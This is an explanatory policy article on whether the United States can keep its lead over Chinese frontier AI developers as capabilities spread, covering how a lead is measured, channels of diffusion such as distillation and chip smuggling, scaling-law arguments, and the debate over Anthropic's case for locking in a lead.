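# Whether a country can keep a lead in frontier AI when capabilities spread quickly

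## What a national lead in AI is and how capability spreads

A country leads in frontier AI when developers based there have more capable AI models than developers anywhere else. These are mostly large language models, programs that produce text and computer code and can carry out long tasks on a computer. The United States has led since 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one score. Over that period, the top-scoring model has always come from an American developer, and the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

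Most of the leading models come from three American companies: OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). China has many more contenders, which 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* sorts into technology giants, such as Alibaba with its Qwen models, and a handful of start-ups. DeepSeek, the most famous start-up, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and alarmed investors in January 2025 with R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. The others include Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models; Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which began at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models; and MiniMax, a smaller rival. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led one widely used ranking in late November 2026, and the highest Chinese entry, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1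 Pro, was below models from several American companies.

### How a laboratory makes a frontier model

AI laboratories begin work on a model by testing designs and data mixtures at small scale, because a mistake in the full-size training run would waste months and a great deal of money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most of the computing budget at AI laboratories goes to these experiments.

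The laboratory then begins pretraining a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called model weights. The network works through an enormous collection of text and code, predicting at each point what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model.

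After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or finish long tasks. Post-training is meant to fix that. The laboratory trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and software rewards success. A computer must be able to check the results, for example by running a set of tests on a program the model wrote. Developers call a task and the software that scores it an environment, and companies buy and sell these environments. Many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article in Interconnects, a newsletter on model development.

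The company then decides how to release the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through a chat page or a programming interface, as the three American leaders do with their best models. It can then charge for each request and cut off customers who break its rules. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, but it cannot recall the copies afterwards. Most Chinese developers release their best models with open weights, though Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 only through an interface.

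Compute and algorithms are two of the four inputs to AI capability. Compute means the chips, data centres and power that a laboratory uses to train and run its models. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic study of how two rival countries might agree to pause, points out that customers, capability research and safety research all compete for the same chips. Algorithms are the methods of training, and better ones get more capability from the same chips. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips but methods three times as efficient has three tenths of its rival's effective compute. Something like this happened with DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the figure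 for o1 is not much better than a guess.

The other inputs are data, including reinforcement learning environments, and people who know which experiments are worth running. According to TIME, the United States controls the best chips and has a larger share of top researchers, while China has more plentiful energy.

### Three measures of a lead

Arguments about who is ahead often run together three quantities that can move apart.

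A lead in months is how long ago the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the lead by this measure was six months.

The capability gap is the difference in ability between the leader and the follower, measured on the same scale at a single date. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Bloomberg's research arm put the top Chinese models 3 per cent behind their American rivals, based on scores on a test called LiveBench. Converting that 3 per cent into months would require knowing how long the American models took to gain it.

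Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped advancing today. No leader has stopped, so every estimate of catch-up time comes from a model or someone's judgement.

The scale matters for all three. A single test is a poor measure of progress because a model close to full marks has little room to improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined score mentioned above, addresses this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. Models need not all have taken the same tests, and the scale has no ceiling. Epoch AI set it so that GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, uses the index to define the frontier as the highest-scoring model available publicly or commercially at a given date. This definition is practical, but it leaves out models that companies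 are using only internally. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch in April 2026.

The three measures can diverge widely, as in this made-up example. Country A's best model scores 200 on some index and Country B's scores 170, and both countries have been gaining 5 points a month. The capability gap is 30 points. Country A scored 170 six months ago, so its lead is six months.

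If Country A stops advancing, Country B's progress slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. Of the 5 points Country B gains each month at the start, only 1 comes from its own research. The other 4 come from copying Country A, which closes a fixed two fifteenths of the remaining gap each month. With 15 points to go, Country B gains 3 points a month, and near the end it gains little more than 1. It covers the first half of the distance in under four months but needs more than eight for the second half, so catching up takes about twelve months, twice the length of the lead.

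In Gan's general formula, the catch-up time is (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/*a*), where G is the gap, *a* is the follower's own progress per month and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. In the example, this is 7.5 × ln 5, or 12.1 months. If Country B had gained all 5 points a month through its own research, it would catch up in six months. The lead in months is therefore a poor guide to catch-up time unless one also knows how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. Gan's main scenario also has a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, but both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations. If the follower in that scenario had as much compute as the leader, the catch-up time would fall to 4.4 months, while the lead would still be six months.

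Some writers instead quote a forward-looking gap, which is the time from the release of the leader's best model to when the follower is expected to match it. For Chinese models in July 2026, scaling01 estimated a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months looking back and roughly 8.6 to 11 months looking forward. The forward figure is not a catch-up time in the sense above, because it extends a Chinese trend that arose while American labs kept advancing and Chinese labs were learning from them.

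### The channels of diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a capability, by any channel, from those who first had it to others. (Economists also use the word for the uptake of AI by firms and public services, which is better called adoption.) ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses "drafting" to mean everything a laboratory gains from coming second. The term comes from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind and keeps pace with less effort. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

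Some channels give the follower a finished capability that it can use as is. Others provide a method that the follower must still carry out with its own chips and staff, or an input that could go into any model.

- Open weights carry a finished capability: anyone with enough hardware can run the model on the day of its release.
- Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, carries part of a finished capability, since the follower still has to train a model of its own. At scale and against the owner's terms or wishes it becomes adversarial distillation, which three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of in September 2026, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported.
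- Papers, technical reports and blog posts carry recipes, often with steps missing.
- The mere news that something works is the smallest piece of a recipe, but a useful one: within months of o1, several other laboratories had similar models.
- Researchers who change employers, or just talk at parties, carry recipes too, along with knowledge of what failed.
- Espionage yields a finished capability if the thief gets the weights, and a recipe if the thief gets code or notes.
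- Suppliers pass on an input when they sell the same data and environments to a second laboratory, often for less than the first one paid.
- Chips are an input, and they reach the follower by legal sale, by smuggling, or by rental of data centres in other countries.
- The leader's models are themselves an input when the follower's engineers use them as assistants in their own research.

A downloaded model can be used immediately, but it does not come with instructions for making its successor. A training method may stay useful for years, but it takes longer to produce results. Epoch AI observes that a laboratory that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need a training run of perhaps three months, during which the rival would keep making progress.

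Governments can control some channels much more easily than others. Export controls on chips may slow the training of future Chinese models, but as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Chip controls also don't stop American models from spreading. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how Chinese developers have trouble buying the newest chips but can still build on open models that American companies trained on them.

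Knowledge flows both ways. American laboratories study Chinese papers and open models, and they hire from the same pool of researchers as Chinese laboratories. A channel that spreads knowledge shortens the lead only to the extent that it helps the follower more than the leader.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes China's homegrown AI capability, which rests on its own compute, talent and data, from capability derived from the United States. If American progress slowed so much that Chinese developers had nothing new to copy, much of the derived capability would stop growing, while the homegrown part would continue to develop.

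### Why a country's lead differs from a company's

A country's lead in AI is the gap between its best model and the best foreign one, while a company's lead is the gap between it and its nearest rival in any country. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore trade places several times a year without affecting the American lead over China.

A national lead is sturdier than a company's in one way, because if one firm falls behind, another from the same country can take its place. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China, the follower, has no single point of failure because dozens of its firms are building competitive models.

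Rival firms split a country's resources. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the compute in a single project is what counts, and both the United States and China spread their chips across many companies and non-AI uses. A country with fewer chips could therefore make up ground by pooling them.

Having several leading firms hurts a country's lead most by making secrets harder to keep. If three American laboratories know the same method, a spy needs to get into only one of them. A national lead is in this respect only as secure as the least guarded of the leading laboratories, since those far behind the frontier have little worth stealing. A company that skimps on security also bears only part of the damage, because its domestic rivals and its government lose as well. Similarly, one firm can give away a capability for the whole country by publishing its model's weights. And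 while a company can choose to hold back a model or slow its research, a country can do so only if its firms agree or its government compels them.

Model rankings don't fully capture a country's position in AI. RAND, a policy research organisation, models competition between two economies using separate gaps in technology quality, intensity of use and hardware capacity. People who accept the same figures for the lead still disagree about what it is worth, and four views are common. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst behind the 3 per cent figure, doubts that American supremacy can last. Anthropic, which sells frontier models and has a commercial stake in the answer, holds that the United States and its allies can lock in their lead, provided they stop making it easier for China to catch up. Kyle Chan testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policy puts using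 AI across the economy ahead of reaching human-level AI first. Others would use a short lead to improve safety through pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States is able to do this because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China.

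## The view that no lead can last

Some writers hold that no country can stay far enough ahead in AI for the lead to matter much, because its rivals will match its best models within months. They cite how quickly capabilities have spread so far, and also the mathematics of training. Each increase in compute improves a model less than the one before, so a country that outspends its rivals should get less and less for its money.

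### The durable lead assumption

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against a policy he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, in which a government drops or postpones safety rules so that its AI developers can move faster than a foreign rival's. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks the policy makes sense only if three assumptions are true. The first, which he calls the durable lead assumption, is that a temporary burst of speed creates a technological gap that rivals cannot quickly close. The second is that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter. The third is that being first adds more to national security than lightly governed AI takes away.

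Supporters of racing have reasons to expect a lead to last. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, export controls keep the best chips from rivals, and customers who have built their work around one company's products find it expensive to switch. Abiri accepts that the American advantages are large. The United States has far more compute than China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

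The capability gap shrank anyway, according to figures Abiri takes from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition maths problems.

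Abiri attributes this mainly to falling costs. Training a model to the level of GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. He also cites DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost $6 million to train, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors. He adds that DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher. Open weights, leaks, security breaches and researchers changing jobs also help followers, so a government that blocks one of these channels leaves the others open.

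He concludes that a country that gives up safeguards for speed accepts lasting risks in return for a benefit that disappears within months. He also doubts that the safeguards slow development much. Chinese developers narrowed the gap while subject to security assessments of generative AI, which China has required since July 2023. Baidu had to hold back Ernie Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it.

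Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought a decisive benefit, such as a breakthrough in defence. People who believe that AI will soon speed up its own development expect such a benefit. In reply, he points to nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology, where he thinks early rules helped the countries that adopted them. This answer is weak because none of those technologies could do the research for its own successor.

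Abiri's figures also stop in February 2025, and the United States still leads. That lead is compatible with his argument, because each American advantage has expired on schedule while American laboratories have kept producing new ones. But he treats a lead that a country keeps renewing much like one that runs out, although the renewed lead is worth more.

### Diminishing returns to compute

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson of MIT make a more general argument in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025). They conclude that as the frontier advances, "meek" models, those trained on a small budget, end up nearly as good as the best models.

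They start with loss, the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Loss is low when the token that actually comes next is one to which the model gave a high probability. Researchers have found that loss falls with effective compute, C, in a regular way:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

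E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because human writing is partly unpredictable. A sets the scale of the remaining loss, and α sets how quickly extra compute reduces it. Gundlach and colleagues use values from earlier experiments, with E at 1.7, A at 1,070 and α at 0.155. At that value of α, ten times the compute removes only about 30 per cent of the loss above E, and removing half takes nearly ninety times the compute.

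If a leader always has ten times the follower's effective compute, and α is rounded to 0.15, the leader's loss above the floor is 10^(−0.15), or 71 per cent, of the follower's. When the follower's is 1.00, the leader's is 0.71 and the difference is 0.29. If both budgets then grow a hundredfold, both figures are multiplied by 100^(−0.15), or 0.50, and the difference halves to 0.15. Another hundredfold increase reduces the difference to 0.07, a quarter of what it was at first, even though the leader still has ten times as much compute.

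The lead in months, however, has not changed. If effective compute grows tenfold a year in both countries, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute always needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level. That delay now puts the follower at less of a disadvantage.

Gundlach and colleagues go further and let the leader's advantage in compute grow. Their meek developer spends $1,000 on training every year. It still improves, because chips give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year and better algorithms multiply the value of that computation by 2.8. The leader gets the same improvements and also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both start with the same budget, C₀, so after t years the difference in loss is:

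A·(3.9^t·C₀)^(−α) − A·(14^t·C₀)^(−α)

The difference starts at zero, rises for about three years and then shrinks for good. When it peaks, the leader is spending about 70 times as much as the meek developer. After ten years the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much, but the difference is less than half its peak. The timing depends heavily on α. With an older study's value of 0.057, the difference peaks after about ten years.

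Chinese developers are hardly meek in this sense, since they are also raising their spending, which should make catching up easier. But the model assumes that every developer gets the same chips for its money and has the same algorithms, which export controls and trade secrets are meant to prevent.

The paper's real-world evidence is thin. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap in scores on a harder version of MMLU had narrowed quickly between models that cost 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens and the best models at any price. But the gap between small models and the best ones had stayed the same or grown.

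### Whether a small difference in loss matters

The argument holds only if a small difference in loss means a small difference in ability, which is what buyers care about, and there are good reasons to doubt that it always does. Gundlach and colleagues themselves point out that only a small part of all text involves arithmetic, so a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic may have barely lower loss than one that has not. They are also unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning, which teaches models things that predicting human text does not, or for direct contests, where a slightly better player may win most of the time.

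*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) limits the conclusion of the earlier paper, which three of its five authors also wrote. It calls a measure of performance "meek" if the difference between two developers eventually vanishes even though one developer's compute keeps growing faster than the other's, and "mighty" if the difference does not vanish. Any measure with a maximum score is meek, because both developers end up close to the maximum. A measure with no maximum is usually mighty, unless it rises extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

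The same models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose a task has many steps, the model fails at each one with a small probability ε, and a single failure ruins the task. The longest task it completes half the time then has about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Fogelson and colleagues show that the error rate falls roughly in line with the loss above the floor. The table applies this to the leader with the constant tenfold advantage, starting from a follower that fails at one step in a hundred.

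| Growth in both budgets | Follower's errors per 1,000 steps | Leader's errors per 1,000 steps | Difference in errors | Follower's longest task (steps) | Leader's longest task (steps) | Difference in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 69 | 98 | 29 |
| Hundredfold | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 138 | 195 | 57 |
| Ten-thousandfold | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 276 | 390 | 114 |

The leader's advantage has shrunk by three quarters when measured in errors but quadrupled when measured in the length of tasks, even though both calculations use the same models.

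Fogelson and colleagues do something similar with real data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. They start a frontier model and a fixed-budget model at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023 and assume the fixed-budget model improves at 55 per cent of the frontier model's pace. After ten years, their formulas put the fixed-budget model less than 3 percentage points behind in its success rate on one-hour tasks. But the longest tasks it can complete half the time take humans only about 67 hours, compared with about 14,000 hours for the frontier model. They call these stylised estimates rather than forecasts, and it is a big assumption that the trend will continue unbroken for ten years.

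Two of Abiri's three measures, MMLU and MATH, have a maximum score, so the gap on them was bound to close as American models neared it, whether or not Chinese models were catching up in other ways. Chatbot Arena has no maximum, so it is better evidence, although votes on chat answers reveal little about long tasks. Fogelson and colleagues also cite research that measured ability on a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that ability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. On such a scale, a tenfold advantage in compute adds the same number of points at every level, so the capability gap stays constant.

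The right measure depends on what a country wants the model for. A chess program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans doesn't need a stronger one. But when two programs play each other, the stronger one still tends to win. Many dangerous capabilities likewise require only a fixed level of skill. For example, once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, a better model adds little to the danger, and other developers will eventually reach the same point. In cyberwarfare, however, attackers and defenders respond to each other, so a small advantage might keep its value indefinitely.

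### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs are central to the view that no lead can last, but they help leaders as well as followers. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys better performance over time.

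If a large developer, a medium-sized one and an individual all have constant budgets while training becomes more efficient, the large developer will be the first to train a model with some new capability. With further improvements, the medium-sized developer can do it too, and eventually so can the individual. But the large developer benefits from the same improvements, and by then it has moved on to capabilities that the others lack. Falling costs therefore show that old capabilities are spreading, but they are poor evidence that a lead is shrinking.

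Pilz and colleagues describe one situation in which followers do catch up. If performance reaches a ceiling, the leader cannot improve further, while the access effect continues to help followers. For example, programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement hardly matters. Rapidly diminishing returns would have a similar effect. Even then, the leader may have gained customers who find it hard to switch.

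Other forces widen the lead. The largest developers have raised their spending much faster than everyone else. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. These developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. The *Meek Models* argument depends on shared progress, and the follower gets less of it if the leader keeps its best methods to itself. Fogelson and colleagues accept that this could slow convergence substantially, but they still expect convergence eventually on any meek measure as long as some progress is shared.

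The strong form of the view, that the frontier itself becomes available to everyone, requires a limit on how much better AI can usefully get. A weaker form claims only that no particular capability stays exclusive for long, and the evidence for it is good.

### What the view implies for racing

Even the weaker form gives reason to doubt that a burst of speed can produce a permanent advantage. In the earlier made-up example, Country B copies Country A and closes two fifteenths of the gap each month. Suppose Country A drops its safety rules for a while and gets 6 points further ahead than it would otherwise have been, a little more than a month's progress. Once the burst is over, copying removes half of the extra lead in about five months and nine tenths of it in about seventeen. Any harm from dropping the rules could last much longer.

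Racing also leads rivals to acquire dangerous capabilities sooner, because they reach each one some months after the leader does. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments use those months to prepare defences, for instance by having the best models find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Chip controls could lengthen this interval, but Fogelson and colleagues think they would only delay rivals in acquiring capabilities that don't require the best model.

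If leads are short-lived, losing one should also be less of a disaster. A country that slowed down for safety and fell behind could copy the new leader, provided that the new leader's models and methods leaked as freely as the first country's own had. Abiri's case against racing would be stronger if he had shown that they would leak that freely.

The clearest evidence against the view would be a well-funded follower trying and failing for several years to reproduce an important capability that the leader had. A lead in months that grew with each generation of models, on a scale with no maximum score, would also count heavily against it. A steady lead of six or seven months would not count heavily against the view, and a shrinking gap on tests that models have nearly mastered would be weak support for it. Even if the lead never grew, the view could be wrong if being a few months ahead let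 a country gain something that its rivals could neither copy nor undo.

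## The view that a lead can be locked in

Many people who expect a lead to last accept that American AI capabilities have reached China quickly. They think the United States allowed this through gaps in its own rules and could stop much of it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper released on 14 May while President Trump was visiting Beijing, makes the most detailed case for this view.

Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation. By then it expects "transformative" AI, which it likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Even if the lead is locked in, Anthropic expects the contest to continue indefinitely, with no outright winner.

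### The chain of reasoning

The argument has five premises.

1. More compute makes models more capable. Anthropic attributes most past gains to compute and thinks that talent, data and clever methods count for little without enough of it.
2. Compute also buys better algorithms, because researchers find them by running experiments. A laboratory with fewer chips can test fewer ideas, so Anthropic doubts that Chinese laboratories can make up for a chip shortage through ingenuity.
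3. AI models are beginning to do AI research themselves, which will make compute more valuable still.
4. China cannot make enough good chips, and export controls stop it from buying them. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.
5. Chinese laboratories have kept up mainly by getting round the controls. They use smuggled chips, rent American chips in foreign data centres, distil American models and use those models as research assistants.

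If all five are true, closing the loopholes would widen the lead, and the extra compute would then bring better algorithms and widen it further.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise. The United States already has far more compute than China, yet its lead is still measured in months, and Anthropic needs to explain why. DeepSeek's success with R1 led many people to ask whether export controls had failed. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion, saying that Chinese progress depended heavily on distillation, which itself takes advanced chips when done at scale. That may be right, but the explanation is hard to refute, because it can treat Chinese models falling behind as evidence that the controls work and Chinese models keeping up as evidence that the controls have loopholes. Diminishing returns to compute and the free movement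 of ideas would also explain a short lead, and closing loopholes would do little about either.

The made-up example of Country A and Country B, where copying supplies four fifths of Country B's progress, shows how much copying a government would have to stop. If Country A blocks some of the copying, its lead grows until the remaining copying is again enough for Country B to keep pace. The table shows how many months ahead Country A is after twenty months, roughly the time from Anthropic's paper to the start of 2028.

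| Share of copying blocked | Lead after 20 months | Lead in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Half | 10 | 12 |
| Three quarters | 15 | 24 |
| All | 22 | Keeps growing |

Country A would need to block about three fifths of all copying to have a twelve-month lead by 2028. Halving Country B's own research without limiting copying would add less than a month to the lead, because a wider gap leaves more to copy. Chip controls could add more than that in practice, since copying also requires chips.

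Anthropic's measures would not stop some kinds of copying, such as learning from published papers. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 or 14 months behind if they did no copying of any kind. If that estimate is right, blocking distillation alone would probably not produce even a twelve-month lead today. The rest would have to come from tighter restrictions on chips or from AI speeding up its own development.

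### The two scenarios

Anthropic asks governments to spend more on catching smugglers, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres. American export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change this by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic wrote. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, laboratories to be able to share information about them, and the government to promote American chips and models abroad.

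In the scenario where governments do these things, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing. China cannot match the best models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Defenders use the time to fix weaknesses in American computer systems, and democracies use it to set rules for AI. Most of the world buys American AI, which brings in more allies and talent, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing.

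In the other scenario, governments leave the loopholes open or loosen the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind in 2028. China adopts AI faster than the United States does, including in its army's hacking units. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres across the developing world. The two companies can export their own older chips because Chinese laboratories are using American ones.

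In the bad scenario, the lead in two years is about the same size as it is today. Anthropic fears that a lead of this size will be worth much less once AI is powerful enough to change the military balance.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the paper offers only two futures. It omits the possibilities that the lead stays short despite tighter controls or widens without new ones, which makes the lead seem to depend entirely on the policy. Ding also doubts that catching up in models would mean China succeeds in using them, since Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

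### Differences among supporters

In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS argues that distillation gets round the defences American companies have built against theft, because nobody has to steal the weights. Once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distil the Chinese copy. CNAS admits that outsiders cannot measure how much this helps. They would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and they have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would cost. CNAS still thinks the evidence justifies acting now, partly because Chinese companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to keep paying for something useless. It is reasonable to infer from this that distillation helps, but not how many months Chinese companies gain from it.

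Congress has shown broad support for denying rivals access to AI technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation in April 2026 and has advanced the MATCH Act, which would align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones.

The Trump administration is less consistent. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 and of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. But the administration defended open-weight models the same week, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, considers China's open-weight releases dangerous because users can remove their safeguards.

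The administration has also been willing to sell chips to China. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes reports that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200s each. The H200 is a powerful chip, though not the newest. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could reverse-engineer it.

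### Whether a wide lead would help safety

Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate. It also thinks Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In CAISI's tests, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. If such models arrived a year or two later, defenders would have longer to prepare, however American laboratories used the time.

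The claim about pressure on American companies is weaker. In Anthropic's good scenario, several American laboratories share the frontier, and they would still be racing each other. They also keep releasing much more capable models in 2028, so they are not obviously using the lead to slow down. Being ahead doesn't necessarily make a government cautious either. In September 2026, Trump played down calls to slow AI development, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

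Ding is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams keep their progress private, and adding competitors increases the danger at low levels of capability but reduces it at higher ones. This finding counts only slightly against Anthropic's position, because it is about the number of teams rather than the size of the lead.

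Anthropic also expects talks with China to go best when the American advantage is large. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar claim in May 2026, saying the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Fudan University's analysis describes the same talks as an American admission that China had become a peer. The history of the talks is consistent with both interpretations. The two governments first met on AI in May 2024, let the talks lapse after Trump returned to office in 2025, and agreed to resume them in May 2026, when the American lead was still measured in months. So talks do not require a lead of 12 to 24 months, though a wider lead might get the United States better terms.

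Measures meant to widen the lead could make talks harder. Ding warns that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if the two countries wanted to verify an agreement through features built into chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants both the controls and cooperation. In his September essay, he called for keeping the controls and wrote that slowing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation.

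### Commercial interest

In *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, a comment in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Tang and Hu (2026) dismiss Anthropic's paper as an attempt to protect the company's profits. Anthropic would benefit from its own proposals, because cheap Chinese models compete with Claude and a law against distillation would protect its main product.

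Anthropic's behaviour is not purely self-serving, however. When it barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services in September 2025, an executive said this would affect revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Li's *Commercial Hype!*, a Chinese-language report in the Global Times. Nvidia, on the other side, also has a financial interest, because it sells the chips in question. Its chief executive would rather embrace Chinese AI than ban it, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*. Ding raises the less obvious problem that many of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic's paper now work for the company or hope to.

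### Replies from China

Chinese officials reject both the accusations and the strategy. In July 2026, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) called the claims about distillation baseless and accused Washington of a double standard, on the grounds that American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also took the very short gap between American and Chinese model releases as a sign of independent work, though fast copying would produce the same gap.

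The ministry went further in September, after the American security agencies issued their accusations. It accused the United States of using state power to protect a monopoly on computing power, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*. It offered talks on equal terms but threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

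Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of business, denied that Kimi K3 was a distilled copy and credited three techniques developed in-house, according to United Daily News' *Kimi K3 accused of distilling Claude*. He said one of them lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens of text as it otherwise would from 40 trillion. His colleague Randy Xia joked that Moonshot deserved a Guinness record if it had distilled Fable and trained K3 in the 15 days between the two releases, according to Wallstreetcn's *White House official accuses Kimi of copying Anthropic*. Xia's timeline is a fair challenge to the claim about Fable, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's accusation in February that Moonshot had distilled older Claude models.

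### The risk of making China self-sufficient

Restrictions also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. In response to earlier chip curbs, the Commerce Ministry said that "tripping others won't make you run faster", quoted in Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). Fudan University's analysis reports that Chinese chips made up more than 41 per cent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025. It also describes Beijing as wary of the H200 sales, which came with American inspections and a payment to the American government. Nvidia had not delivered any of the H200s by late May 2026.

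The 41 per cent figure shows that Chinese buyers are switching, but a large share of a market short of foreign chips may still mean little compute. Anthropic replies that China began its main chip programmes years before the controls and has made little progress on the hardest parts of the supply chain.

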